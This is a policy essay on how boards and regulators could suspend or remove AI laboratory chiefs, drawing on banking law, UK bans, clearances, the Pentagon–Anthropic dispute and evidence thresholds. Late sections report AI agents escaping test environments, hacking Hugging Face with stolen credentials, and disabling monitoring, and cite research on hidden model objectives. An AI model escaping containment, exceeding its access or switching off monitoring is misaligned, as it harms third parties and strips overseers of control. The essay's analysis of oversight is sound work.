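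Much of this reasoning depends on the grand jury, a separate body that had already found probable cause. In *Gilbert v. Homar* (1997), the U.S. Supreme Court again allowed suspension before a hearing, this time of a state university police officer whom police had already arrested and charged. A regulator that suspended a laboratory chief on its own evidence would have no such outside confirmation. *Mallen* is therefore good support for a fast suspension after an indictment, but weaker support for one based on a regulator's suspicions.

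Mallen's case also shows why regulators want a fast route. The FDIC had already held long hearings in the autumn of 1986 on removing him under the ordinary three-part test, but the administrative judge withdrew before deciding, and the proceedings were never finished. By the time the Supreme Court ruled, an appeals court had upheld Mallen's criminal conviction and his bank was in receivership.

### Approval before appointment in Britain

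A British bank cannot appoint a chief executive or other senior manager until financial regulators approve the candidate as "fit and proper", a test of honesty, competence and financial soundness. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can later withdraw its approval or ban the person from senior jobs across the industry. The manager can take the case to the Upper Tribunal, a specialist court that hears the evidence afresh.

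Jes Staley, the former chief executive of Barclays, lost such a case. In 2019 he approved a letter in which the bank told the FCA that he had not had a close relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Staley had described Epstein in emails as one of his "deepest" and "most cherished" friends (FCA, 2025). The letter also falsely stated that their last contact was well before he joined Barclays in 2015. According to the barristers' chambers Outer Temple, the FCA decided in 2023 to ban Staley and fine him £1.8 million, and he challenged the decision in a 14-day trial.

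In *James Edward Staley v The Financial Conduct Authority* (2025), the Upper Tribunal considered whether Staley had acted without integrity, whether he had been open with the regulator, and whether he was still fit for a senior post. According to Fountain Court (2025), the judges found that he knew the letter was inaccurate when he approved it and that he had recklessly misled the FCA. They upheld the ban as "reasonably open" to the regulator and cut the fine to £1.1 million, the law firm Mishcon de Reya reports. This test gives the regulator some leeway, because a tribunal can accept a ban as reasonable without being sure it would have imposed one.

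The ban became final in July 2025, almost six years after the letter. Staley had left Barclays in November 2021, soon after the regulators showed him and the bank their preliminary conclusions, so the investigation forced him out long before there was any order. A regulator with a credible threat of removal may seldom need to carry it out. This is useful if the chief is dangerous, but a dangerous regulator could also use the threat to force out a chief without a formal order.

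The case of Markos Markou is much smaller but closer to the problem of a controlling founder. Markou was the chief executive, sole director and shareholder of a mortgage broker, so no board could dismiss him. The FCA decided in January 2021 to withdraw his approval over conduct between 2015 and 2017, as A&O Shearman's *Court of Appeal overturns Upper Tribunal decision* (2025) explains. The Upper Tribunal told the FCA to reconsider the ban, but the Court of Appeal restored it. The FCA issued its final notice in July 2025, after the Supreme Court refused to hear his appeal. Under British law, a ban normally does not take effect until the appeals are over. A regulator could remove the head of a founder-controlled laboratory in the same way, but he could stay in office for four years while he appealed.

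### Security clearances and stock-market bans

American companies that hold classified material need a facility clearance. Under part 117 of Title 32 of the *Code of Federal Regulations*, each must name a senior management official who has ultimate authority over its operations. That official must be a US citizen with a personal clearance at the same level as the company's. If the chief executive holds this position and the government revokes his or her clearance, the company must put someone else in charge of the cleared operations or lose the classified work.

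A company can often comply with clearance rules without dismissing its chief. It can move the classified work into a subsidiary whose head has a clearance, and formally exclude the parent company's chief from classified information. A laboratory that earns most of its money from ordinary customers could also give up the contracts. Clearance rules therefore put pressure on a company but don't give the government a dependable way to remove its chief.

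The power to revoke security clearances is also easy to abuse. Since the Supreme Court decided *Department of the Navy v. Egan* in 1988, judges have rarely questioned the merits of decisions to deny or revoke clearances. In April 2025 Donald Trump ordered officials to revoke the clearance of Chris Krebs, who as head of the government's cybersecurity agency had rejected Trump's claims about the 2020 election. Trump also suspended the clearances of others at SentinelOne, the security company where Krebs was an executive. Krebs resigned about a week later. The president had no legal power to dismiss a private company's executive, but he got much the same result by penalising Krebs's colleagues.

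Now that Anthropic and SpaceX have listed their shares, a federal court could also remove their chiefs for securities fraud. Under the Securities Exchange Act, the court can ban someone who has committed such fraud from serving as an officer or director of any listed company, if the fraud shows the person to be unfit. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has to ask for the ban. In September 2018 it asked for one against Musk over his tweets about taking the carmaker Tesla private. They settled two days later, and Musk gave up Tesla's chairmanship for three years but remained chief executive.

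The SEC's power to ban executives protects people who buy shares, and most of the people a laboratory could harm own none. A laboratory chief who lied to investors about a dangerous model might face a ban, but one who secretly made the company's systems loyal to himself might not, unless he also misled investors about it.

| Existing power | Can the chief lose authority before a hearing? | Can he still use his shares to elect directors? | Does the government vet the successor? |
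|---|---|---|---|
| US bank removal | Yes | No | It can, by a separate order |
| UK ban on a senior manager | Not normally | Yes, unless another order prevents it | Yes |
| US facility clearance | He loses access to secrets but keeps the job | Yes | Yes, for security |
| SEC request for a ban | Not normally | Yes | No |

If officials can only remove a laboratory's chief, the board or shareholders choose the successor, who may well continue the same policies. If officials can also reject candidates, they can keep doing so until the company proposes someone who will do what they want. Vetting works well in banking, where thousands of ordinary institutions need competent managers, but with only a handful of laboratories, it would come close to letting the government appoint their heads.

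### Today's AI laws reach the company

None of the main AI laws lets an official suspend or remove a laboratory chief. Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can investigate the providers of the most capable models and make them restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A laboratory with a turnover of €50 billion could therefore be fined up to €1.5 billion. These fines fall on the company and do not require it to replace its chief.

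California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties and allows up to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois' SB 315 also appears to place such duties on developers. These fines are small for companies that spend billions on computing power, and they would hardly deter a chief bent on misusing a model.

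SB 53 requires large developers to give safety staff an anonymous internal channel for reporting dangers, and to share those reports with officers and directors every quarter. If an employee accuses an officer or director, the company must not share the report with that person. A warning about the chief can therefore reach the board without going through the chief, and the board decides what to do about it.

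A regulator can deal with many dangers by issuing orders to the company. If the Commission has a model withdrawn from the market, for example, it matters little who runs the company. Such orders work less well against a chief who misuses a model that the company has never released. The regulator would first have to find out that the model existed, and the chief would then decide whether the company followed the order.

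The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology executives signed on 29 September 2026, adds some oversight but no removal power. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it is voluntary. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it asks each company for four layers of control: technical safeguards, an internal team that checks that they work, an outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the safeguards and the team, and an independent board committee that receives the team's and the auditor's reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

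An auditor who reports straight to directors would have helped OpenAI's board in 2023, which depended on what Altman and his subordinates chose to tell it. But the accord covers the behaviour of models, and neither the auditor nor the committee has a stated duty to examine the chief's behaviour. The government does not appoint the auditor, and the companies are to work out the standards among themselves. Yeni Safak's *Trump signs Super Intelligence safety accord with tech CEOs* lists Musk and Zuckerberg among the signatories, and each of them can choose the directors who would make up his company's independent committee. The accord allows for governments to turn its commitments into law later, and legislators who did so could add a duty to report misconduct by the chief.

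### What the Pentagon wanted from Anthropic

In early 2026 the American government put heavy pressure on Anthropic over a policy it disliked. Anthropic held a $200 million contract with the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, and had been the first frontier company to put its models on classified networks. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the company refused to let the military use its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted a contract that allowed every lawful use.

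Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Dario Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to agree, according to Bot Mutiny's account of the court record, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026) reported that Hegseth also ordered military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic and called the decision "final". He signed the formal findings on 3 March, four days after announcing the result. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* (2026) noted that the government normally reserves such a label for foreign adversaries.

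Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked one designation in March and ruled it unlawful in August, finding that the government had punished a critic. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), she also thought it inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after labelling it a danger. The second designation remained in force, and a week later an official announced that Anthropic was still a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026).

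On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld that second designation by two votes to one. The 2018 law behind it covers the risk that someone may "manipulate" how a product works. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic does this when it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. He and Judge Neomi Rao accepted that the company might have "noble intentions", but held that its motive was irrelevant, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

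Anthropic has asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) expects the court to grant the rehearing because, since 2018, the full court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases.

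The government did have a serious argument. An army needs to be able to rely on its tools, and a supplier who can change a model's behaviour has some power over military operations. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the judges cited times when Claude had refused government tasks, although Anthropic had later resolved these refusals. Few people would have objected if the Pentagon had merely bought a different model, but Hegseth's first order went much further and tried to cut Anthropic off from companies that also did business with the military.

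Hegseth did not try to remove Amodei, and no law gave him the power to do so. If he had been able to suspend a chief for endangering national security, he could also have threatened Amodei with suspension on 24 February. Anthropic could survive the loss of military contracts, and seven founders share control of its votes. A threat against one man's job would have been simpler to carry out, and it might have been more effective if his successor knew that the same thing could happen again. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that 17 former officials, in a filing supporting Anthropic's request, warn that the ruling lets any administration punish companies that fall out of favour. That warning would apply more strongly to a law that let the government remove a company's chief.

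One dispute with one administration does not show that every government would behave this way. But a removal law lasts for decades, and its drafters cannot choose who will use it.

### Can narrow grounds keep the government honest?

Listing a few precise grounds for removal might not prevent abuse, because a court can read them broadly. The law that the D.C. Circuit applied was supposed to be precise. Its definition included the words "sabotage" and "maliciously", and Anthropic argued that these limited the whole definition to bad motives. Judge Katsas read "manipulate", another word in the definition, on its own and found that a company's openly declared safety restrictions were enough to meet it.

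The three-part test for bankers would have given Anthropic a better defence. The Pentagon might have met the first two parts by calling the restrictions an unsafe practice that harmed national security, but it would also have had to show that Amodei was dishonest or had wilfully disregarded safety. That would have been difficult, since he had stated the restrictions openly and defended them as safety measures. A removal law for laboratories should keep a similar requirement. It could also state that refusing a contract or criticising the government is never a ground for removal.

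Narrow grounds for removal protect less against an official who has already decided to remove someone and is looking for a reason. In August 2025 Trump sent Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor with for-cause protection, a letter declaring her removed because she might have made false statements on mortgage agreements. She sued, and a district court kept her in office while the case continued, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. The allegation, true or not, had nothing to do with her decisions on interest rates. Most chief executives have signed enough documents for a determined investigator to find something wrong, so a statute should require misconduct connected with the laboratory's systems or with the chief's duties there.

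### Can an American commission be independent?

The usual way to keep politicians out of such decisions is to create a commission whose members the president cannot dismiss at will. Congress set up the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) on that principle, and the Supreme Court upheld the arrangement in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* in 1935. In March 2025, Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the FTC, without claiming she had done anything wrong. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the restriction on dismissing her was unconstitutional, and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains the decision.

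An AI commission that could suspend laboratory chiefs would be enforcing federal law, much as the FTC does. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president could almost certainly dismiss its members whenever he liked. If three of five commissioners refused to suspend a chief whom the president wanted gone, he could replace them and seek another vote. Anthropic's trust can similarly replace a director who is reluctant to remove a chief, but the president, unlike the trustees, has a military to equip, which could give him his own reason to want a chief removed.

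Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that Chief Justice John Roberts left some exceptions, acknowledging that not every office created by Congress carries executive power and naming the Federal Reserve and the federal courts as examples. Congress could try to model an AI regulator on the Federal Reserve, but the comparison looks weak because the Federal Reserve's special treatment owes a lot to its history and its control of the money supply. A new body whose main task was to police companies would look much more like the FTC.

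The ruling also makes the bank model less reassuring. The Federal Reserve is only one of the agencies that can remove a banker. Another is the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks and has always served under the president. If the power is safe only when its holder is independent of the White House, some of the officials who hold it today do not meet that condition.

A state could give its own regulator this power, because *Trump v. Slaughter* concerns the president's authority over federal officials. New York has placed its RAISE Act office inside the department that supervises the state's banks and insurers. But governors may have their own political reasons to act against a company. Several states could also issue conflicting orders about the same chief, and Congress could override all of them.

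### How fast would a court have to be?

Judicial review is the strongest of the safeguards if it is prompt. In California, Anthropic won a temporary order within about a month and a final ruling after six months. In Washington, the D.C. Circuit refused in April to pause the designation, even though the judges thought that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm". Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported that the judges promised to work quickly, but they took another five and a half months to rule. A company can wait that long, but a chief suspended for seven months would return, if at all, to a laboratory that somebody else had run through several generations of models.

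In the cases of Slaughter and Cook, interim orders determined who exercised the power of the office during the lawsuit, without deciding who was right. Slaughter won in the district court, which ordered the government to reinstate her, and the appeals court refused to suspend that order. The Supreme Court then suspended the order while it considered the case, according to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional*. Slaughter was therefore out of office for months before the final ruling, while Cook kept her seat during her own lawsuit.

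Under Section 1818, a suspended banker has ten days to ask a court for a stay, but the judge has no deadline for ruling on the request. A law for laboratories could instead end a suspension automatically unless a judge confirms it within, say, 14 days. The government would then have a strong reason to present its evidence quickly. An official acting only on a grievance could still disrupt a laboratory for two weeks, but could not keep its chief out any longer without a judge's approval.

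Congress could go further and make the regulator ask a judge first, as the SEC must. Federal judges can already issue a restraining order for up to 14 days without hearing the other side, if waiting would cause irreparable harm. An official with evidence that a chief was about to copy a model could get an order the same day. The judge would play roughly the same role as the grand jury in Mallen's case, checking from outside the agency that the accusation has a basis before the chief loses his authority. Federal judges hold office for life, so the president could not replace one who refused.

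Judges would still be likely to defer to the government. Few can assess evidence about an AI model for themselves, and they tend to trust the government when it invokes national security. The four judges who have ruled on the merits of the Anthropic designations split evenly, though they applied different laws. Lin examined the government's motives and found retaliation. Katsas and Rao asked whether the department had "ample support" for its fears, which is a much easier standard for the government to meet. A judge who applied their standard to a suspension would probably approve most requests written by a competent government lawyer. The statute would have to require judges to weigh the evidence for themselves and to refuse a suspension if the government's real aim was to change the laboratory's policy.

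## What grounds should count, and how strong must the evidence be?

A judge with 14 days to confirm a suspension, or a board that must vote on one tonight, needs to know which facts count against the chief executive and how strong the evidence must be. The possible grounds fall into six kinds. Each has an observable sign, but the sign may have an innocent explanation, so the rule should name a check that would show whether it does.

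| Ground | Observable sign | Innocent explanation | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incapacity | The chief gives contradictory orders or misses decisions | Exhaustion, grief or a short illness | Examination by doctors whom the board and chief chose in advance |
| Deceiving the deciding body | Directors and staff have heard conflicting accounts from the chief | The facts changed, or somebody misheard | Comparison of the chief's written answers with records made at the time |
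| Ordering staff to bypass safety or security rules | A model has no record of a required test | An emergency, or an exception that the rules allow | Whether the chief recorded the exception and promptly told the safety committee |
| Private use of models, computing power or hidden model loyalties to gain power | A large computing job has no named project | Secret work that the board approved | Tracing who ordered the job, and an outside examination of the model and its training data |
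| Compromise by a foreign state or criminal group | Undisclosed contacts or payments | A private relationship, or an approach that the chief rejected | A counter-intelligence inquiry by people who do not report to the chief |
| Criminal charges | An indictment | A mistaken or political prosecution | Whether an independent court or grand jury has tested the evidence, and whether the charge bears on the job |

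Incapacity and compromise need not involve fault. If a gang kidnaps a chief executive's child, he is a victim, but he should not remain in control of a dangerous model. The legal test for bankers would not cover him, because it requires dishonesty or disregard for safety. For these two grounds, a trigger should allow suspension on full pay without a finding of blame. A chief executive would then have less to lose by reporting a threat against himself.

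The ground about bypassing rules should distinguish breaking rules from taking risks, which chief executives are often entitled to do. Otherwise, every disagreement about risk could become an accusation of misconduct. Altman has the authority to approve an OpenAI release that safety staff oppose, but he would be breaking the rules if he ordered staff to skip the safety assessment or hide its result from the safety committee.

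Private use of the company's systems is probably the hardest ground to establish. Laboratories hide plenty of legitimate work from their own staff, so secrecy alone proves little. It would help if the independent directors kept a register of secret projects, because a large job missing from it would need an explanation. Finding a hidden loyalty inside a model takes more work. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested a related problem in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth failed, but it could only question the model, without access to its internal workings or training data. A chief executive with skilled engineers might hide a goal better than the researchers did.

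### What executive contracts call "cause"

American listed companies have to file their top executives' contracts with the SEC, and many of these contracts define "cause". The definitions mostly affect severance pay, which a board usually owes if it dismisses an executive without cause. Executives' lawyers therefore negotiate narrow definitions. A laboratory that copied one into its charter as the only basis for removal would be restricting its power to remove the chief executive with language written to protect an executive's pay.

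Michael Ovitz's contract as president of Disney shows how narrowly cause can be defined. Disney could withhold his severance only for gross negligence or malfeasance. It let him go in December 1996, after 14 months, and he received about $130 million. Shareholders sued, arguing among other things that his dishonesty had given Disney cause. Disney's chief executive, Michael Eisner, had written that he did not trust Ovitz. But Chancellor William Chandler, who decided the case in Delaware in 2005, found no concrete evidence that Ovitz had told a material falsehood while in the job. Sutskever's charge that Altman showed a pattern of lying might also have failed under such a clause, because a court would have required evidence of a specific lie.

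Refusal to cooperate with an investigation is easier to prove. Leslie Moonves left the broadcaster CBS in September 2018 after several women accused him of sexual misconduct, which he denied. That December the board announced that it had cause to withhold $120 million in severance, and one of its reasons was that he had wilfully failed to cooperate fully with the company's investigators. Moonves took the dispute to arbitration, which ended in 2021 with the money going back to the company. Investigators know whether a chief executive has refused an interview or deleted messages, even when they don't yet know what he did before the investigation. A trigger should therefore list obstruction as a form of deceiving the deciding body.

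A board can also make deception easier to prove by asking precise questions. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the chief executives of listed companies to certify their financial reports, and knowingly certifying a false report can be a crime. A laboratory could ask its chief executive to sign a similar statement every quarter, saying whether anyone has run a frontier model outside the logged systems and whether the chief executive has overruled a safety assessment. A false answer in that statement would be harder to dispute than a charge that the chief executive was "not consistently candid", the phrase OpenAI's directors used, because that charge depends on a judgment of character.

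Disability clauses work too slowly. Contracts commonly define disability as an inability to do the job for somewhere between 90 and 180 days. Many stock plans use the definition in section 22(e)(3) of the US tax code, which requires an impairment likely to cause death or last at least 12 months. These periods sensibly stop a company from dismissing an executive who gets ill. But a chief executive with a serious head injury would not meet either definition for months, so a laboratory needs a separate rule that transfers authority to a deputy within a day or two and returns it on recovery.

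### Automatic rules, listed grounds and free dismissal

Whoever sets the grounds must also decide how much room to leave for judgment. An automatic rule takes effect when a stated event occurs. Listed grounds require the deciding body to judge whether they have been met, while dismissal without cause requires only its votes.

The main advantage of an automatic rule is that nobody needs the courage to vote for removal. Donald Sterling owned the Los Angeles Clippers basketball team through a family trust, of which he and his wife, Shelly, were the trustees. The trust's terms removed a trustee once two doctors certified that he was mentally incapable. In spring 2014 a recording of Sterling's racist remarks became public, and the league banned him for life. Two doctors then examined him and certified that he was incapable, and Shelly Sterling agreed to sell the team for $2 billion. Sterling complained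 that his wife had tricked him into the examinations, but a Los Angeles judge upheld his removal that July.

The clause worked against a rich and furious owner who would never have agreed to go. But the person who arranged his examinations wanted a sale that he opposed. The doctors may have been entirely right about him, but a rival at a laboratory who could choose the doctors could use the same process against a healthy chief executive.

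An outsider can also trigger an automatic rule. French police arrested Pavel Durov, the head of the messaging service Telegram, in August 2024, and magistrates placed him under formal investigation over crimes that the service's users had allegedly committed. If Telegram had automatically suspended its chief on any criminal accusation, an accusation by officials in one country would have been enough to suspend him. Numerical thresholds can be evaded or triggered by mistake. If a private computing job of more than 10,000 chip-hours triggers a suspension, a dishonest chief can run two jobs of 9,000 each, and an engineer who mistypes a project code may set off the rule.

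Letting the board dismiss a chief executive without having to show grounds avoids these problems. Nvidia's bylaws make no exception to this power for founders, as Mint explains, and the board may delegate it to a committee. However, directors who don't want to dismiss the chief executive never have to explain why.

A combination of the three would work better than any one alone. The board would keep its freedom to dismiss without cause, but once a safety committee or a sufficient number of employees presented credible evidence of a listed ground, the directors would have to meet within days, vote, and record their reasons. A chief executive could not win his job back by showing that the evidence fell outside the list, because the list would not limit the board's power to dismiss him. Automatic suspension would cover only a few events that are hard to fake or trigger by mistake, such as an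 indictment by a domestic grand jury for a serious crime connected with the job, or a refusal to let authorised investigators see the laboratory's logs.

### Huang's return and the problem of compromise

Jensen Huang's departure from Nvidia lasted 11 days. On 17 November the board's chair, Harvey Jones, told investors that the directors did not intend to reinstate him. On 23 November they voted unanimously to do so, according to IBTimes UK's *'Does Not Intend to Reinstate'*. The directors announced that they were satisfied with his candour and that senior government officials had given them confidence that his return posed no risk to national security.

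In just over two weeks, Nvidia's board backed Jensen Huang, accepted his resignation, ruled out his return and reinstated him. The directors' investigation into the foreign-intelligence reports was supposed to inform the decision, but it was still going on, according to IBTimes Australia's *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Brief Exit*. In *‘Stay, with less’*, Lin (2026) relayed experts' doubts that directors who had known Huang for so long could judge him.

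The board may still have reached the right answer. The Justice Department has not publicly concluded that the businesswoman at the centre of the reports was a spy, and her former company denies wrongdoing. But the board relied heavily on the government, and the directors could hardly check the officials' view because none of them had national security experience. President Donald Trump had also publicly urged the board to take Huang back, and he wrote afterwards that the attorney general had confirmed there was no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang. This only partly answers the question, because a person whom a foreign service has targeted or blackmailed may have broken no law.

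A trigger for compromise should therefore require the inquiry to finish before anyone makes a permanent decision either way. It should also name in advance investigators who already hold security clearances, so that the board does not have to rely on a politician's account of the secret evidence.

### How sure must the deciding body be?

The right amount of proof depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. The law professor John Kaplan applied this reasoning to trials in 1968, and it also applies to removing chief executives. Let *p* be the probability that the chief executive is dangerous, *K* the harm from keeping a dangerous one, and *R* the harm from removing one who should have stayed.

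If the board keeps the chief, the expected cost is *p* × *K*. If it removes him, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *R*, because the removal is a mistake only if he was harmless. Removal is the better choice when *pK* is greater than (1 − *p*)*R*, and rearranging gives the threshold:

*p* > *R* / (*R* + *K*)

If wrongly removing a chief executive is as bad as wrongly keeping one, the threshold of proof is 50 per cent, which matches the "more likely than not" standard of ordinary civil cases. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that means one wrongful conviction is as bad as ten wrongful acquittals, the threshold is ten elevenths, or about 91 per cent.

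Suppose a laboratory's board rates the harm of keeping a dangerous chief executive (*K*) at 60 and the harm of removing a harmless one (*R*) at 40. Removal is then justified only if the probability that the chief is dangerous is above 40 per cent. If suspending a harmless chief does only 5 units of harm, the threshold for suspension is 5/65, or about 8 per cent.

Suppose that 2 per cent of laboratory chiefs are dangerous, and that a certain sign is ten times as likely to appear in a dangerous chief as in a harmless one. Among 1,000 chiefs, 20 are dangerous and 980 are harmless. If half of the dangerous chiefs show the sign, then one in 20 of the harmless ones does too, so 10 dangerous chiefs and 49 harmless ones show it. A chief who shows the sign therefore has about a 17 per cent chance of being dangerous. The board should suspend him and investigate, but it doesn't have enough evidence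 to remove him.

Suppose the investigation finds a second, independent sign of the same strength. Of the chiefs who showed the first sign, 5 of the 10 dangerous ones and about 2.5 of the 49 harmless ones would also show the second. The probability that the chief is dangerous therefore rises to about 67 per cent, and the board should remove him.

On these figures, suspension looks better than removal however strong the evidence is, because the calculation assumes that suspension prevents the same harm at an eighth of the cost. That assumption holds only while the suspension lasts. When it ends, the board has to either restore the chief executive's authority or end it permanently, and the 40 per cent test matters for that decision.

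### Why people will disagree about the numbers

Nobody can measure *K*. A director who fears that a chief could use AI to seize control of a country might put it at 6,000 instead of 60. The threshold for removal then falls to 0.7 per cent. Because 2 per cent of chiefs are dangerous to begin with, she ought to dismiss every chief, even without evidence against them.

She has forgotten the successor, who may also be dangerous. If 2 per cent of successors are dangerous, removal carries an extra expected loss of 0.02 × *K*. With *K* at 6,000, the threshold becomes about 2.6 per cent, so she would still need some evidence, but very little. With *K* at 60, the successor only moves the threshold from 40 to 41 per cent.

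*R* is just as open to dispute, because it depends on whose losses count. Nvidia's shares rose by roughly 30 per cent when Huang came back, which gives some idea of what his absence cost shareholders. But OpenAI's rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions could exclude such losses. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign over OpenAI's restructuring, regards that rule as the most important concession the attorneys general won. If investors' losses made up 30 of the 40 points in *R*, leaving them out would lower the threshold for removal from 40 per cent to 14. The single sign that justified only a suspension would then justify removal. An OpenAI director could reply that a collapse in the company's value would damage the mission too, so some of the 30 points should still count.

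The starting figure of 2 per cent is also a guess. If the true share of dangerous chief executives is 0.2 per cent, one sign raises the probability to only 2 per cent, too low even for a suspension. If the share is 10 per cent, the same sign raises it to 53 per cent, enough for removal. A board should not calculate a verdict from numbers this uncertain. But if directors wrote them down beforehand, they could see whether they disagree about the evidence or about the stakes, and a chief executive's friends would find it harder to raise the standard of proof once they knew whom it would affect.

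Directors can also mislead themselves by counting the same evidence twice. The probability rises from 17 to 67 per cent only if the second sign is independent of the first. In 2023 Sutskever's memo relied heavily on Murati, so although the memo and her own complaints looked like two sources, a mistake of hers could appear in both. If the second report is only twice as likely to appear under a dangerous chief as under a safe one, because it relies on the first, the probability rises from 17 to 29 per cent and stays below the threshold for removal. Before a vote, somebody should trace each allegation back to the person who saw the event.

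### Does a model's misconduct count against the chief?

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped from a sealed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in Hugging Face's servers. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges in a lawsuit he filed on 16 November that about 700 agents took part over two and a half days. He also alleges that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* stresses that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 separate confirmed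 attacks.

Bonta blames the people in charge of OpenAI for the attack, which he called "the predictable result of an internal culture" that put growth before safety, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. But he sued OpenAI's foundation and its commercial company, not Altman. OpenAI replied that he was singling it out for a problem every major laboratory has found. No court has ruled on the claims.

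There is a case for holding the chief executive responsible for a grave incident whatever he knew. He sets the budget and the deadlines, and if he could lose his job over such an incident, he would have a strong reason to prevent it. The board would also avoid a long argument about his state of mind.

OpenAI's reply points to the main objection, which is that incidents may happen under careful and reckless chiefs alike. That would make an incident weak evidence of which kind a company has. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes Anthropic's disclosure that its Claude models also got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. Suppose that 60 per cent of laboratories with a dangerous chief have an incident in a given year, against 40 per cent of the rest. If the probability that a chief is dangerous was 2 per cent before an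 incident, it rises only to 3 per cent afterwards. Removing chiefs for incidents would also give them a reason to hide incidents, and much of what the public knows about OpenAI's failures comes from its own reports.

The chief's behaviour around the incident is better evidence. Bonta alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed", in CBS's words, signs of earlier escapes, and the difference is crucial when judging a chief. If the warnings never reached Altman, the company has a reporting problem, but if he read them and ordered the tests to continue without better controls, the board might have grounds to remove him for bypassing safety rules. A grave incident should therefore start an inquiry into what the chief knew, when he knew it, and how soon he told the board, rather than lead to removal by itself. But if the board has ordered a particular safeguard and the same failure happens again because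 the chief did not install it, the directors have something specific to act on, whether or not he meant any harm.

### Records and witnesses

All these tests assume that evidence about the chief reaches people who don't answer to him. Computer logs are the obvious first source, because a chief who uses a model privately leaves traces of who ran it, when, and on how many chips. An administrator with enough access can alter an ordinary log, but engineers can make changes detectable by adding to each entry a short digital fingerprint of the entry before it. Changing an old entry then alters its fingerprint, and every later entry stops matching. If an outside body receives the newest fingerprint every hour, the laboratory can't rewrite the whole chain without detection. Public logs that work this way already help web browsers catch forged website certificates.

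Fingerprints protect only what the system records, so a chief might have the logging switched off, or an AI system might disable it. According to Boone's account of the lawsuit, OpenAI reported in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The logging system should therefore run on machines that neither the chief nor the models can control, and an unexplained gap in the record should be a reason to call the board.

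Employees can explain what the logs mean if they are not too afraid to speak. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three people who had worked on safety for breaking its rules on "accessing and handling sensitive company information", according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe OpenAI dismissed them over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but Balesni reported that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried about searches of their personal phones. Such fear can keep evidence from a board even if all three dismissals were justified.

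California's SB 53 forbids large developers from punishing employees who report a catastrophic danger, but it covers only those whose job is to assess or manage such risks. An accountant who noticed unexplained spending on computing power would have to rely on general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of lawbreaking. A laboratory could close this gap in its own rules by allowing any employee to take any document to listed recipients, such as the independent directors and the evaluators, without breaching a confidentiality policy. Only the independent directors should then be able to approve the dismissal of someone who has recently made such a disclosure.

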